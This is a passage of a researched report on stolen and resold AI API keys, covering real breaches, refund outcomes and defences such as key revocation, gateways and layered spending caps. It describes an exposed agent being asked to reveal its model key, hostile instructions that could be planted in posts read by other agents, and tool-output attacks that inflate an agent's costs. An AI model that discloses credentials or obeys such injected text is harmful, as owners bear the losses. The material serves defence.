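By early 2025, resellers were pooling keys. One of their proxies held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. The proxy spread customers' requests across many accounts so that no account's bill would rise enough to alarm its owner.

In 2026 Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research and incident response arm, described a much larger trade. It calls the theft "token jacking", using "token" to mean the key, and the resale services "transfer stations". A transfer station takes a customer's request, attaches one of its own keys and passes the request to the provider. Many run on the same few open-source programs, such as new-api, which hide the real keys, rotate them and bill the customers.

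Unit 42 says it has handled cases in which thieves added exposed credentials to a transfer station within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 names no victims, and it has a reason to stress large losses because its report promotes Palo Alto's AI gateway and other defences. Google, which also sells security services, reports bills of up to $1 million. METR and Railway don't sell such defences, and their disclosed losses of $600,000 and $740,000 make Unit 42's figure easier to believe.

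Cheap access doesn't prove that a reseller uses stolen keys. Google's researchers think Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, can profit only by using stolen keys, because a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. But Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) lists other sources of cheap access, including free credits from new accounts created in bulk, stolen payment cards, and customer-support chatbots hijacked to answer the resellers' own customers.

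### From leak to bill

An attacker used an agent to steal a model key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, a researcher had put an AI-written app on a rented server behind a Google login. A fault in the app silently turned off the login, leaving the app open to the internet for several days in March 2026. The attacker asked the agent for its model key, set up lasting access to the server and used the stolen key for three weeks. Krebs on Security reported that an exposed OpenClaw interface can reveal the same kind of key.

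METR didn't notice because it often uses huge numbers of tokens in its own tests. The model's developer had also donated the credits, so there was no bill to alert anyone.

Keys also leak through public code. In June 2024 the security firm Permiso put an Amazon key on GitHub to see what would happen. Attackers tried it within minutes but didn't use it heavily until about 40 days later, when they sent 75,000 prompts in two days, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. Infected software packages are a newer route. Unit 42 describes packages that copy credentials from a developer's machine and then infect whatever that developer publishes.

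Thieves usually check a key before they use it heavily. Google's researchers saw one group send requests too small to set off the owner's alerts. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz, which Google owns, tracked keys stolen from two companies. In both cases, the thieves tested the key with a single request from a home internet address within 30 minutes of the theft.

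The first company's key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably from someone checking that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone used it for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. After a week, the other company's key turned up in what looked like a resale pool and received 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. Wiz estimates that the two thefts together cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or about six cents per successful call. In Google's case, the thief's calls cost about $2 each, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the bill.

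### The platform breaches of October 2026

Both companies had stored their keys with an outside platform. Developers often rent a platform to run their software and save their keys there as environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts. Someone who breaks into the platform can take many customers' keys at once. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame a single group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing as a result.

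An attacker broke into Railway, a hosting company, on 20 October through an unknown flaw in the machines that build customers' software. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that Railway had encrypted its customers' variables, but the attacker found out how to decrypt them. Up to 100,000 workspaces may have been affected. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* adds that the attacker searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys.

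Four days earlier, someone had broken into OpenCode Console, which stores a team's model keys so its members can use the models without seeing the keys. OpenCode called this a distillation attack, meaning that someone used the stolen access to train another model on the models' answers. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users* reports that experts questioned that description because nobody had shown what the keys were used for. Railway also suspects distillation but hasn't established it.

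### Keys that were already public

Some victims had published their keys on purpose. Websites that show a Google map often contain a key that any visitor can read. The key was originally meant only to identify the site's project, but if somebody later turns on Gemini, Google's AI model, in the same project, the key may also work for paid model calls. Truffle Security found 2,863 active Google keys exposed in this way, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*.

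Danan, a Google customer, told The Register that he had followed Google's advice when he made his Maps key public (*Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*). Another $5,000 in charges appeared during the five minutes he spent looking for their source. Almost all of his bill was for video and images from services he had never used. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a member of a Brazilian family that runs a tyre shop describes a $14,000 bill from the same cause. Google's automated alert came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.

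### Moltbook's own keys

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is sometimes mentioned alongside these thefts because it exposed about 1.5 million API keys soon after its launch in January 2026. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) explains that Moltbook gave each agent that registered a key for posting on the site. The site's public code contained another key that gave anyone access to the database where all the agents' keys were stored.

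Someone who stole an agent's Moltbook key could post under its name, for example to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency, but couldn't use the key to buy model calls. Fewer people were also affected than the number suggests, since Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* counted only 17,000 people behind the agents.

The exposure could still have cost some of them money. A few thousand private messages were also readable, and Fortune (2026) reports that some contained complete credentials for outside services such as OpenAI. Nobody has said how many of the credentials worked or whether a thief used any. Outsiders could also change the database, and could have put hostile instructions into posts that other people's agents would read.

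### Who pays

Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money. The reported cases from 2026 are more mixed.

| Victim | When (2026) | Charges | Last reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-developer firm in Mexico | 11–12 February | $82,314 | Google cited the customer's duty to protect its keys |
| METR | March | $600,000 in credits | No bill, because the credits were donated |
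| Danan | By May | $10,138 | Google said it found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund |
| Brazilian tyre shop | 10 June | $14,000 | Owners asked Google for a refund and disputed the charge with their bank |
| OpenCode users | From 16 October | $450 to $1,700 in individual reports | OpenAI returned credits, and OpenCode was reimbursing users |
| Railway customers | October | $740,000 in total | Depends on the provider, with Railway covering the rest |

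Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the Mexican firm normally spent $180 a month and that its developer said the bill would bankrupt it. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes another victim, who was charged about $19,000 on a Maps key from 2018 and was still waiting for a resolution after two months.

Railway's customers did better at recovering their losses. Amazon and Google had begun issuing refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one, and Anthropic was still in discussions. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, refused refunds under its terms of service. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers wouldn't. Unlike a small firm that can't explain how its key leaked, a victim whose key leaked from a company that admits the breach has evidence of theft and someone else to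 ask for the money.

### Defences against theft

**Short-lived credentials.** Kirk, who works for the login company Okta, recommends that a separate service issue agents credentials that expire soon. The people who used the two keys Wiz traced waited four and seven days, so a credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to them. It would have helped less in Google's case, where the thief was spending about $125,000 an hour. A thief who controls the agent's machine can also keep requesting new credentials.

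**Network restrictions.** Some providers let an owner limit a key to certain network addresses. A transfer station elsewhere then can't use the key unless the thief can send requests through the owner's machine, as METR's attacker probably could have. The owner also needs a fixed address, which a laptop that moves between networks doesn't have. The second key that Wiz traced had restrictions of some kind and still allowed more than a million successful calls, so the owner has to check what a restriction blocks.

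The owner of a Maps key can't restrict it to a short list of IP addresses, because visitors' browsers send it from everywhere. The owner can instead restrict the key to Maps, which would have stopped the charges to Danan and the tyre shop.

If every agent has its own key, the owner can see which one is spending and shut it off without stopping the rest. METR's heavy testing hid the use of $600,000 in credits within its account's total, but METR might have noticed a small app using that much under its own key. Separate keys don't help much if they are all stored in one place. Moltbook, for example, gave every agent its own key but exposed them all together.

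**A gateway that holds the real key**, the relay suggested earlier for the inbox assistant, would have left METR's agent with no key to reveal. The attacker could then have used the model only while they had access to METR's server.

A gateway used by many agents is also a valuable target. OpenCode Console was one such gateway, and its users had trusted it to protect the keys that leaked. In November 2026, Amazon reported that attackers had spent about a month using AI agents to find exposed gateways and take their keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. They used the stolen keys to pay for the model calls that found more keys. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that some attackers got in through default administrator passwords and unfinished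 installations. The owner of the inbox assistant therefore needs to keep the gateway on a private network and update it as carefully as the agent.

| Case | Defence that would have helped most |
|---|---|
| The two keys Wiz traced | Credentials that expired within hours |
| METR | A gateway, and an app that refused all visitors when its login failed |
| Railway and OpenCode customers | Keys that worked only from the platform's own addresses |
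| Danan and the tyre shop | A Maps key that worked only for Maps |
| The Mexican firm | Faster revocation, as nobody has reported how the key leaked |
| Moltbook | Access rules on the database, and no outside credentials in messages |

A stolen key needs to be revoked quickly, which means telling the provider to refuse it from then on. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* warns that deleting a key from OpenCode Console doesn't revoke it, so a thief's copy keeps working. After the OpenCode breach, Anthropic and Google blocked keys they thought were compromised, but owners can't rely on that. Amazon noticed Permiso's leaked key on the day it went online but took more than a month to restrict it.

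Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* relays advice to create a replacement key before revoking the old one, so that the owner's software keeps running. That makes sense for a key that may have leaked. But when a thief is already spending $1,000 a minute, as in Danan's case, the owner should revoke the stolen key first, even though the agent will stop.

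Revoking one key may not be enough if the thief also has administrator rights. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one group that tried to create more keys after stealing one, and another that kept creating and deleting accounts to get around usage limits. Thieves with administrator rights can also remove spending limits and turn off alerts, according to Unit 42. The owner then has to lock the thief out of the administrator account and delete every key and account the thief created.

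## Whether spending limits contain the loss without stopping useful work

A spending cap only limits calls that pass through the system enforcing it. A cap on the owner's machine doesn't limit what a thief can spend by using the model key elsewhere. A cap on the owner's account with the provider does, but once it is reached, it stops the owner's assistant as well.

"Unbounded consumption", OWASP's term for uncontrolled use of a model's resources, ranks sixth on its 2026 list of risks to language-model applications, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The security firm Invicti notes that it ranked tenth on the previous list. The entry now focuses on attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker, and on the resources that reasoning models use.

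### A billing matter or a permission

Some owners manage token costs only by setting an alert and a monthly limit with the provider. The provider meters every call on the account, including a thief's, and nothing running on the owner's machine can bypass the limit. The owner has no extra software to build or maintain. The most expensive attack session that Zhang and colleagues recorded cost $3.40, so an owner could easily spend more on preventing such sessions than they would lose to them. A control that wrongly drops a customer's enquiry could also cost more than the attack.

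Zhang and colleagues take the opposing view, that spending is a permission the host should grant or refuse before each call. They argue that letting an agent use a tool shouldn't by itself let the tool's output add charges to every later call. The provider receives a valid request from a paying customer and can't tell whether the task needs all the text in it. Only the host has both the task and the budget, and can decide whether to make another call. A monthly limit could also fail to stop a bad tool until it has spent the whole month's budget.

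### What the providers enforce

The providers' controls differ in whether they refuse calls and how quickly.

| Control | What it covers | What happens at the set amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Monthly spending | The owner gets a notification and calls continue |
| OpenAI hard limit | An organisation or one project | Calls fail, after a short delay |
| Anthropic spend limit | An organisation or one workspace | Calls fail until the time given in the error message |
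| Gemini project cap | One project | Calls stop after about ten minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service | The service pauses, after a reporting delay |
| AWS Bedrock budget action, as Khan describes it | One AWS account | AWS withdraws access |

An owner has to switch on OpenAI's hard limit separately, and OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that spending can slightly exceed it while the system catches up. Anthropic's *Rate limits* says customers can set their own limit anywhere below their account tier's maximum.

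Older advice about OpenAI's spending limits may be wrong, because the limits have changed more than once. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer gave a test project a $1 budget, exceeded it and received only a warning email. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits had become notifications, although the documentation still called them hard limits. Hard limits are available again, but the customer's test is still worth repeating, since it costs about a dollar and shows whether calls fail once the budget is spent.

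Google is the most specific about how long spending caps take to act. Its *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says project caps take about ten minutes and that customers pay for anything they use in the meantime. Google Cloud offers a separate cap that pauses a chosen service, and its *Manage spend cap budgets* lists the Gemini API among the eligible services. Because this cap can also act late, Google Cloud suggests setting it a little below the most the owner can afford. It emails administrators at 50%, 80% and 100% of the cap.

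The cost of a delay depends on how fast money is being spent. An agent that makes one 80-cent call a minute would spend $8 in ten minutes. The thief who used Danan's Maps key was spending about $1,000 a minute and could have spent $10,000 in the same time. PPC Land reports an intermediate case, where a developer's charges grew by $200 in the 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys. A provider's cap therefore works well against a looping agent but poorly against a fast thief. A limit on calls per minute would help with the thief, because it limits what they can spend before the cap takes effect.

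A user in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, another OpenAI forum thread, points out that the best time to attack a project with a monthly cap is the start of the month, because the whole allowance is still unspent. Google's spend caps also reset automatically at the start of each period, so a loop that nobody has fixed can start spending again.

Khan rates AWS's budget actions above any customer-side control if everything runs in one AWS account. Budget actions can't set separate budgets for several agents within one session or cap total spending across several providers. An owner should also check how late AWS counts usage, because withdrawing access based on old figures would leave the same kind of gap as Google's delay.

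### Gateways, hosts and single calls

An owner can also set limits closer to the agent.

| Where the limit sits | Does it stop a thief with the provider's key? | Can it stop one job and leave the rest running? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider account | Yes, after a delay | No | Everything on the account or project stops |
| Gateway | No | Yes, if it can tell jobs apart | Some services may not go through it |
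| Host | No | Yes | An agent with a shell may be able to change it |
| Single call | No | It only shortens the call | The agent can make another call |

A gateway suits a team or an owner with several agents. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes one that caps each developer's spending by day, week or month and refuses the next request from anyone who has passed their cap. A gateway's cap covers only the calls sent through it. The customer who tested the $1 budget had considered a gateway, but couldn't find one that supported everything they used from OpenAI, including real-time connections and fine-tuning.

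Operators can easily set a maximum output length for each request, but this does little to reduce spending when an agent's costs come mostly from input, as they did in the Clawdrain tests.

Many agent programs limit the number of steps instead of the cost. Khan tested the step limits in three popular toolkits, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, against a spending cap of about half a cent. With a model that wrote long answers, spending reached 1,395% of the cap, or about seven and a half cents. A step limit stops an endless loop, but the owner can't use it to predict what the loop will cost.

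### Checking the price before the call

A program can check the budget before or after each call. Khan found that two common tools, the LiteLLM gateway and a cost counter modelled on AgentGuard, check afterwards, so they allow one call too many. The extra call hardly matters with a $100 budget and ten-cent calls, but it matters much more when a single call can cost more than is left in the budget.

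To check beforehand that the budget covers a call, the host must calculate the most the call could cost. If the context is 100,000 tokens at $4 per million, and the host allows up to 2,000 tokens of output at $15 per million, the call can cost at most 43 cents. If the budget has 50 cents left, the host sets aside 43 and makes the call. If it has only 40 cents left, the host refuses the call. When a call goes ahead and the model writes only 500 tokens, about two cents go back into the budget.

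Khan built this kind of check in the programming language Rust and compared it with the three step limits and the two cost tools. With a two-cent cap on Claude Sonnet 4, each of the five existing tools overspent in all 30 of its runs, while Khan's program overspent in none. The 30 runs amount to fewer than 30 independent tests, because Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer each time. A further 160 runs with more varied answers produced no overspending and no wrong refusals.

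The programming language made no difference for a single agent. A four-line Python counter using the same cost estimate also never overspent. An owner with one agent can therefore prevent overspending with very little code, as long as the code checks the limit before each call and estimates the cost high enough.

Several agents sharing a budget can overspend despite such a counter. Suppose $1 is left and two agents each want to make an 80-cent call. If both check the counter before either has recorded its spending, they spend $1.60 together. Programmers call this a race, and 11 entries in Khan's catalogue involve agents delegating work in ways that allow it. In Khan's reproduction, the unprotected version overspent in all 30 runs. A Python version with a lock, which lets only one agent check and deduct at a time, never overspent.

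Khan's Rust program helps prevent two agents from using the same budget, because code that allows it won't compile. Few owners can use this protection now, since roughly seven or eight in ten of the catalogue's incidents involve Python projects. It also doesn't work across several machines, so Khan recommends a shared quota service for those setups.

A spending limit can block useful work if the host overestimates what a call will cost. Khan's simplest method, which bases the estimate on the length of the request in bytes, set aside 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. The host gets the excess back after each call, but near the end of a budget it will refuse calls that the budget could have covered. Counting the tokens exactly brings the estimate close to the real cost but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

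The cost of using reasoning models is harder to predict because they produce hidden tokens while working on an answer, and providers charge for them. Khan reports that the maximum output length doesn't reliably limit these tokens, and that first estimates of their number have been wrong by a factor of ten. Khan would rely mainly on the provider's settings for how much a model may reason, with the budget check as a second safeguard.

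### Four checks in the host

Zhang and colleagues add three checks to the limit on spending, so that the host can stop an attack before the money has gone. They tested three settings:

| Check | What it limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context size | Input tokens per session, and per turn | 20,000 and 8,000 | 50,000 and 20,000 | 200,000 and 100,000 |
| Growth | Extra input compared with the previous call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
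| Tool calls | Turns in a row with tool calls, calls per turn, and calls in total | 3, 2 and 10 | 5, 3 and 15 | 10, 5 and 30 |
| Cumulative spend | Cost of the session so far | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth check can also trip on a smaller increase if it is large compared with the first call. On the moderate setting, "large" means more than three times the first call's size, but the check ignores increases of 2,000 tokens or less.

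In a replay of 41 recorded attacks, each spanning several calls, every setting stopped all 41. The growth check acted first in 40 of them. With that check switched off, five of the six types of attack cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before another check stopped them.

Recorded attacks can't adapt to the checks the way a live attacker could. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by constructing seven sequences with the moderate limits in mind. Most of the sequences avoided the growth check, and the most expensive cost 10.5 cents before the host stopped it. They also ran 25 live attack sessions. The checks stopped 23, and a provider's limit on request size stopped the other two. But no attacker had weeks to study the checks and redesign the attack around them.

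This gap matters less here than in tests of a model's resistance, because the check on total spending is simple arithmetic. An attacker who avoids the other three checks can spend at most the session's budget plus the cost of one more call. But none of the four checks limits the number of sessions, so an attacker can come back repeatedly, and a thousand sessions at ten cents each would cost $100.

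The moderate growth check stopped only two of 1,050 harmless runs, but the moderate limit on tool calls interrupted all 60 of the longer ordinary jobs, which needed eight to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then changed that limit to act on long sequences of tool calls only when the context was also growing. The new version interrupted none of the 60 jobs, although the spending check still stopped seven of them.

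The moderate setting would also have blocked Dong and Lu's ordinary OpenClaw request on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used 61,000 input tokens and cost 19 cents, exceeding both the session and spending limits. Zhang and colleagues say owners should choose their own limits instead of copying the ones in the experiments.

A host can also reduce the cost without refusing calls by shrinking old tool results. In another experiment with two providers, Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks that depended on earlier tool results. When the host deleted those results, the agent completed two of the 12 with each provider. When ordinary software replaced them with short summaries of the facts, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 30% more than summarising them. The software has to pick out the facts that matter, which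 is easier for an invoice than for a long email thread.

An owner can't expect the tools to supply these limits. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories of MCP servers and related software, collected up to March 2026. Only 71 contained any visible safeguard of the four kinds, and none had all four. Tool developers also have little reason to manage their users' model bills. The scan mainly covered tools, so it doesn't show how many agent hosts lack limits.

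### Budgets that grow with progress

A fixed budget stops a useful but expensive job at the same point as a wasteful one. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the budget as the agent made progress. Each job started with 10 cents, and the host raised the limit to 13 cents when the agent had reached seven of ten milestones and to 16 cents after the tenth. Ordinary software checked the milestones, so neither the agent nor a tool could get more money by claiming progress.

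An agent running on Mistral Small 4 attempted 24 harmless jobs under each policy. It completed 22 with the growing budget and 13 with a fixed limit of ten cents. The fixed limit interrupted nine jobs, and the growing budget interrupted none.

The growing budget had an advantage because it allowed up to 60% more spending. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a fixed limit of 16 cents, and just as many of these jobs might have finished under one. But a fixed limit of 16 cents would also let a job that was making no progress spend the full amount.

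The order of the runs also affected the result. With the fixed limit, the agent completed four of 12 jobs when those runs came first and nine when they came second, possibly because the provider's cache then made the input cheaper. With the growing budget, it completed 11 of 12 either way. The growing budget seems to help, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit.

Many jobs don't have ten steps that software can verify. For an invoice, the host could check that the agent has saved the file, found the amount and matched the supplier. Checking its progress on a tactful reply to a complaint would be much harder.

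### Budgets that a retry can't renew

If each retry counts as a new job with a new budget, an agent that keeps failing can keep spending. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, address this by dividing a task into fixed subtasks and giving each a single budget, based on what similar work cost in harmless runs. Restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget. Before each call, a gateway sets aside the most that call could cost, much as Khan's program does.

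When a subtask runs out of money or gets stuck, the host can try to rescue it with a separate recovery fund. The whole task shares this fund, and nothing refills it. The host first rebuilds the context from facts it has verified, leaving out suspect tool results.

Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated customer-service tasks. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no such budgets. These results are for the heaviest version of each attack, on the model Qwen3.8-Flash:

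| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Reduction with budgets | Tasks completed, without and with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points fewer with budgets |
| Padding in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The budgets helped most against the attacks that used the most tokens. False errors hardly raised the token use of the agent without budgets above the 179,400 it used when nobody attacked it, so budgets could save little there. Without an attack, the agents with and without budgets both completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens.

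With the recovery fund, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks under attack, depending on the type of attack, compared with 21% to 31% without it. A host that stopped at the limit, with no recovery fund, would have saved money by leaving most tasks unfinished.

This design fits a company that handles refunds or bookings, where someone can list the subtasks in advance and a database shows whether each one is done. It is a poor fit for an assistant that handles whatever arrives in the mail. Chen and colleagues also assume that the maximum output length limits what a call costs, but Khan says this assumption fails for reasoning models.

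### When the cap becomes the outage

A spending cap limits how much money an attacker can cost the owner, but it also lets an attacker stop the assistant by using up the budget. If each email costs the owner ten cents and the assistant has a single limit of $4 a day, a stranger can reach the limit with 40 emails. The owner loses at most $4, but the assistant stops answering everyone else until the next day. A cap that covers a whole company account is worse, because one flooded mailbox could also stop the company's other agents.

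Raising the spending cap makes an outage harder to cause but increases the possible loss. Dividing the budget works better. If each message has its own limit, the assistant can set aside a message that reaches it and continue with the next. If mail from strangers has a separate allowance, a flood from unknown addresses doesn't stop replies to existing customers.

Caps can also block legitimate use when nobody is attacking. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that Google had refused their calls for about 15 hours although they had used less than half of their cap. This is a single unconfirmed complaint, but an owner whose business depends on the assistant needs a way to notice that it has stopped, whatever the cause.

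An alert sent at half the usual limit gives the owner time to find out whether the assistant is busy or under attack.

### A layered budget for the inbox assistant

Suppose the inbox assistant handles 20 messages a day from known contacts and 10 from strangers, at about ten cents each, within the range that Fiu's owner paid. Requests from the assistant's owner cost another dollar a day. An ordinary day then costs $4, and a 31-day month costs $124. The host checks for new mail with ordinary software and calls the model only when some has arrived, so an empty inbox costs nothing.

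| Limit | Amount | Enforced by | What happens when it is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from one email or page | 20,000 tokens | Host | The host cuts the rest and tells the owner |
| Output from one call | 2,000 tokens | Provider, at the host's request | The answer stops |
| One message, including retries | $0.25 | Host | The host flags the message and moves on |
| Strangers' mail, per day | $1.50 | Relay | New strangers wait until the next day |
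| Known contacts' mail, per day | $3 | Relay | Their mail waits for the owner |
| Owner's requests, per day | $1.50 | Relay | The relay asks the owner to raise the limit |
| Account, per month | $200 | Provider | All calls fail |

The relay, which holds the model key on another machine, needs to enforce the daily limits because the assistant has a shell and might be able to change settings on its own machine. A hijacked assistant could still mislabel a stranger's email as coming from a known contact, but the three allowances together would cap the loss at $6 a day.

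The message limit contains the loss from most faults. The earlier retry loop, which cost $102 without caching, would stop after ten calls, at 24 cents, if the host counts every retry toward the same message's limit.

The 50,000-token attachment would have cost $2. The host now passes on only the first 20,000 tokens, and with a 5,000-token starting context, each call costs about ten cents. The assistant gets two calls before the spending limit stops it. If the attachment is a real contract, this isn't enough, and the owner has to approve more money for that message.

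A thousand junk emails would have cost about $100, but the strangers' allowance runs out after 15 of them, and known contacts still get answers. The main drawback is that a new customer who writes that afternoon has to wait. The owner can reduce this problem by filtering spam first and checking the waiting messages in the evening. The mail server also has to verify senders' addresses, or an attacker could pose as a known contact and use up the allowance for known contacts too.

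The $200 account limit is slightly above the $186 that the daily limits allow in a 31-day month, so the assistant should never reach it. If spending does reach it, either the relay has failed or someone else is using the key. The assistant should have its own project at the provider so that the limit doesn't stop the owner's other work. A thief who spends quickly could still run up far more than $200 before the limit takes effect, and the owner would need to revoke the key.

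These amounts depend on the model and the kind of mail. An owner could record the cost of each message for two weeks, set the per-message limit a little above the cost of the most expensive genuine message, and raise it if it trips every day.
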